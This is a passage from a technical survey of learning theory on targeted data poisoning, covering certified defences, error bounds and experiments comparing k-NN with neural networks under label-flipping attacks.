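Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that this is still possible, with certificates, when an attacker knows the test input and can replace b of the m training examples, as long as b/m shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. Their learner works much like DPA and splits the data into about √(bm) parts. With a million examples and 100 replacements, that makes 10,000 parts of 100 examples, and the attacker can poison at most 1% of them. As the dataset grows and b/m shrinks, the parts get larger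 and the share of poisoned parts falls.

If the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, however small, the result reverses. Gao and colleagues prove this with two circles, one above the other. Points on the upper circle are labelled plus and those on the lower one minus, so a horizontal plane between them separates the labels. The attacker picks a target on the upper circle and flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the opposite arc of the lower circle, after which a tilted plane fits every label.

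This is the heron argument again. The poisoned set looks like a clean set for which the tilted plane is correct, so a learner that gets close to zero error on such clean data must misclassify the target. With enough data, the attacker can cause this error on almost any target.

The second result covers any learner that can learn linear classifiers in this sense, including any deep network that can do so, whatever its design. The positive result covers only the vote of many models, each from a learner with a proved guarantee on clean data, so it doesn't cover an ordinary network trained once on all the data.

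The threshold also depends on the data. For learners that output a single linear classifier, on inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, Gao and colleagues show that the critical share of poison is on the order of 1/√d. The constants differ widely between the guarantee and the attack. For d = 10,000, their examples imply that a learner can certify 99% of inputs against poison in 0.002% of the data, and that an attacker who poisons 20% of the data can fool it on 99% of inputs.

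### The best possible error rate

A learner can avoid the problem of the hoops by accepting some errors even on clean data. Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, worked out how many. If an attacker can replace a share η of the examples and some classifier in the class is perfect, the lowest error rate that a learner can guarantee is on the order of

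η · d,

where d is now the VC dimension of the class. This is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane it is three, because a line can separate three points in a triangle however one labels them, but no four points have this property.

Their learner also splits the data and takes a vote, but it fixes the size of the parts at about 1/(7η). If η is 0.1% and there are 50,000 examples, it trains about 350 models on 143 examples each, and the attacker's 50 replacements affect at most 50 models. With more data, it trains more models, but still on 143 examples each. This fixed size keeps the learner robust, but also prevents its error from falling to zero as the dataset grows.

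The theorem of Hanneke and colleagues agrees with the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Learning a class of VC dimension d to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of d clean examples, and the theorem implies that the learner can keep its error low only if η is well below 1/d. But the theorem concerns average error over test inputs under the worst distribution for the class, whereas the conjecture concerns a single input and the actual data distribution.

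Hanneke and colleagues' lower bound applies to every learner, including k-NN and deep networks as people train them. It is rather weak, though, because it guarantees only that some distribution exists on which the attacker can force an error rate of min(cηd, 1%), for some constant c. They say the constants in their upper and lower bounds are far apart.

The upper bound is no use for large networks. They can usually fit any labels on their training set, even random ones, which suggests that their VC dimension is at least the number of training examples. If so, replacing just one of 50,000 examples makes ηd at least 1, and the bound no longer rules out any error rate.

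### When no classifier is perfect

Noisy labels make poisoning more harmful to a learner that always returns the same answer for the same data. Suppose doctors label an ambiguous scan "benign" exactly half the time, and the training set has 10,000 such labels. No learner can correctly predict the next doctor's label more than half the time. But an attacker who knows that label and can change up to 100 training labels can make a majority vote wrong about 98% of the time, by pushing the majority to the other side.

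Hanneke and colleagues proved that for every deterministic learner, an attacker can in some cases force an error rate at least twice that of the best classifier in the class. They left open whether randomness would help.

Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) proved in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that a randomised learner can keep its error within about √(dη) of the best classifier's, up to logarithmic factors, and that no learner can do better in general. If d is 1 and η is 1%, this gap is on the order of 10 percentage points, compared with 48 in the example above. Their learner picks a classifier at random, and a classifier's chance of being picked falls exponentially as its training error rises. Replacing a few examples changes these probabilities only a little, as in differential privacy.

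A learner can achieve the same guarantee even if the attacker sees its random choices in advance. Collecting more data doesn't remove the limit. For every learner, there is a single distribution on which the attacker can force an excess error of this order at infinitely many dataset sizes.

The lower bound again applies to every learner, including ordinary networks. The upper bound applies to an ideal learner that can compare all the classifiers in a class. Gradient descent follows only one path through the possible weights, and the randomness in its starting point and order of examples doesn't guarantee that it meets the upper bound.

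### Guarantees for simpler models

Most certificates guarantee only that poison can't change a prediction, which may have been wrong even without the poison. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2022) provides certificates that the prediction is correct.

Such a guarantee needs an assumption about the true labels. Suppose the true rule is a linear classifier and the attacker has replaced at most 1% of the examples. The true rule then misclassifies at most 1% of the poisoned training set. If every linear classifier that meets this 1% limit gives an input the same label, that label must be correct. Balcan and colleagues obtain results for linear classifiers on certain well-behaved distributions, including the normal distribution. This argument would rarely apply to deep networks, because networks that fit the training data equally well often label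 a new input differently.

Steinhardt and colleagues bound the average damage to a model instead of certifying individual predictions. Their defender removes outliers and then trains a model with a convex loss, such as a support vector machine. The method repeatedly finds the permitted example on which the current model has the highest loss, adds it to an attack, and adjusts the model. This produces an attack and an upper limit on the training loss that any attack could cause. For a fixed outlier filter, the gap between the loss this attack causes and the upper limit shrinks as the number of poisoned examples grows.

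"Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks" (2017) reports tests of a filter that knew the true centre of each class. On handwritten 1s and 7s, and on photographs of dogs and fish, none of the attacks tested raised the error rate above 4%, even with 30% poison. The certified limits were 7% and 10%. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker far more ways to make poison that the filter would miss.

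A real defender has to estimate the centres from data that may contain poison. With 30% poison, an attacker could shift these estimates and raise the error rate on the handwritten digits to 40%. With 5% poison or less, both image datasets were still provably resistant.

These limits are approximate because they assume that training and test loss are close, and that the filter removes little of importance from the clean data. Computing them also requires the clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for testing a defence before deployment. The dog and fish experiment used features from a trained network, so the method can cover a network's last layer if the rest is frozen and free of poison. It doesn't cover training the whole network, because an attacker might steer the training into a bad local minimum.

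Suya and colleagues later explained part of the variation between datasets. They proved that, for idealised data, linear models resist even the best indiscriminate attack if the classes are far apart, each class has little spread, and the attacker can't use extreme inputs. In their 2023 experiments, 3% poison raised the error rate by less than four percentage points on some pairs of digits but by over 30 on a spam dataset.

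### k-NN and networks under the same attack

Gao and colleagues also compared k-NN directly with neural networks. For each MNIST test digit, they added copies of that digit to the training set, labelled as the class the model ranked second. Networks were more accurate than k-NN on clean data but more vulnerable to the attack. With a large k, k-NN was slightly less accurate on clean data but more resistant to the attack. An exact count of the neighbours' votes showed that it was still about 80% accurate when the attacker could replace 100 of the 60,000 training examples separately for each test digit.

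The true difference may be larger than these 2021 experiments show, because adding mislabelled copies of the target is close to the best possible attack on k-NN, while a network may have weaknesses that this attack doesn't exploit. Two standard methods against overfitting, dropout and L2 regularisation, improved a network's accuracy on clean data but reduced its accuracy under attack. Gao and colleagues suggest that models that fit their training data more closely are easier to poison because they also fit the poison more closely.
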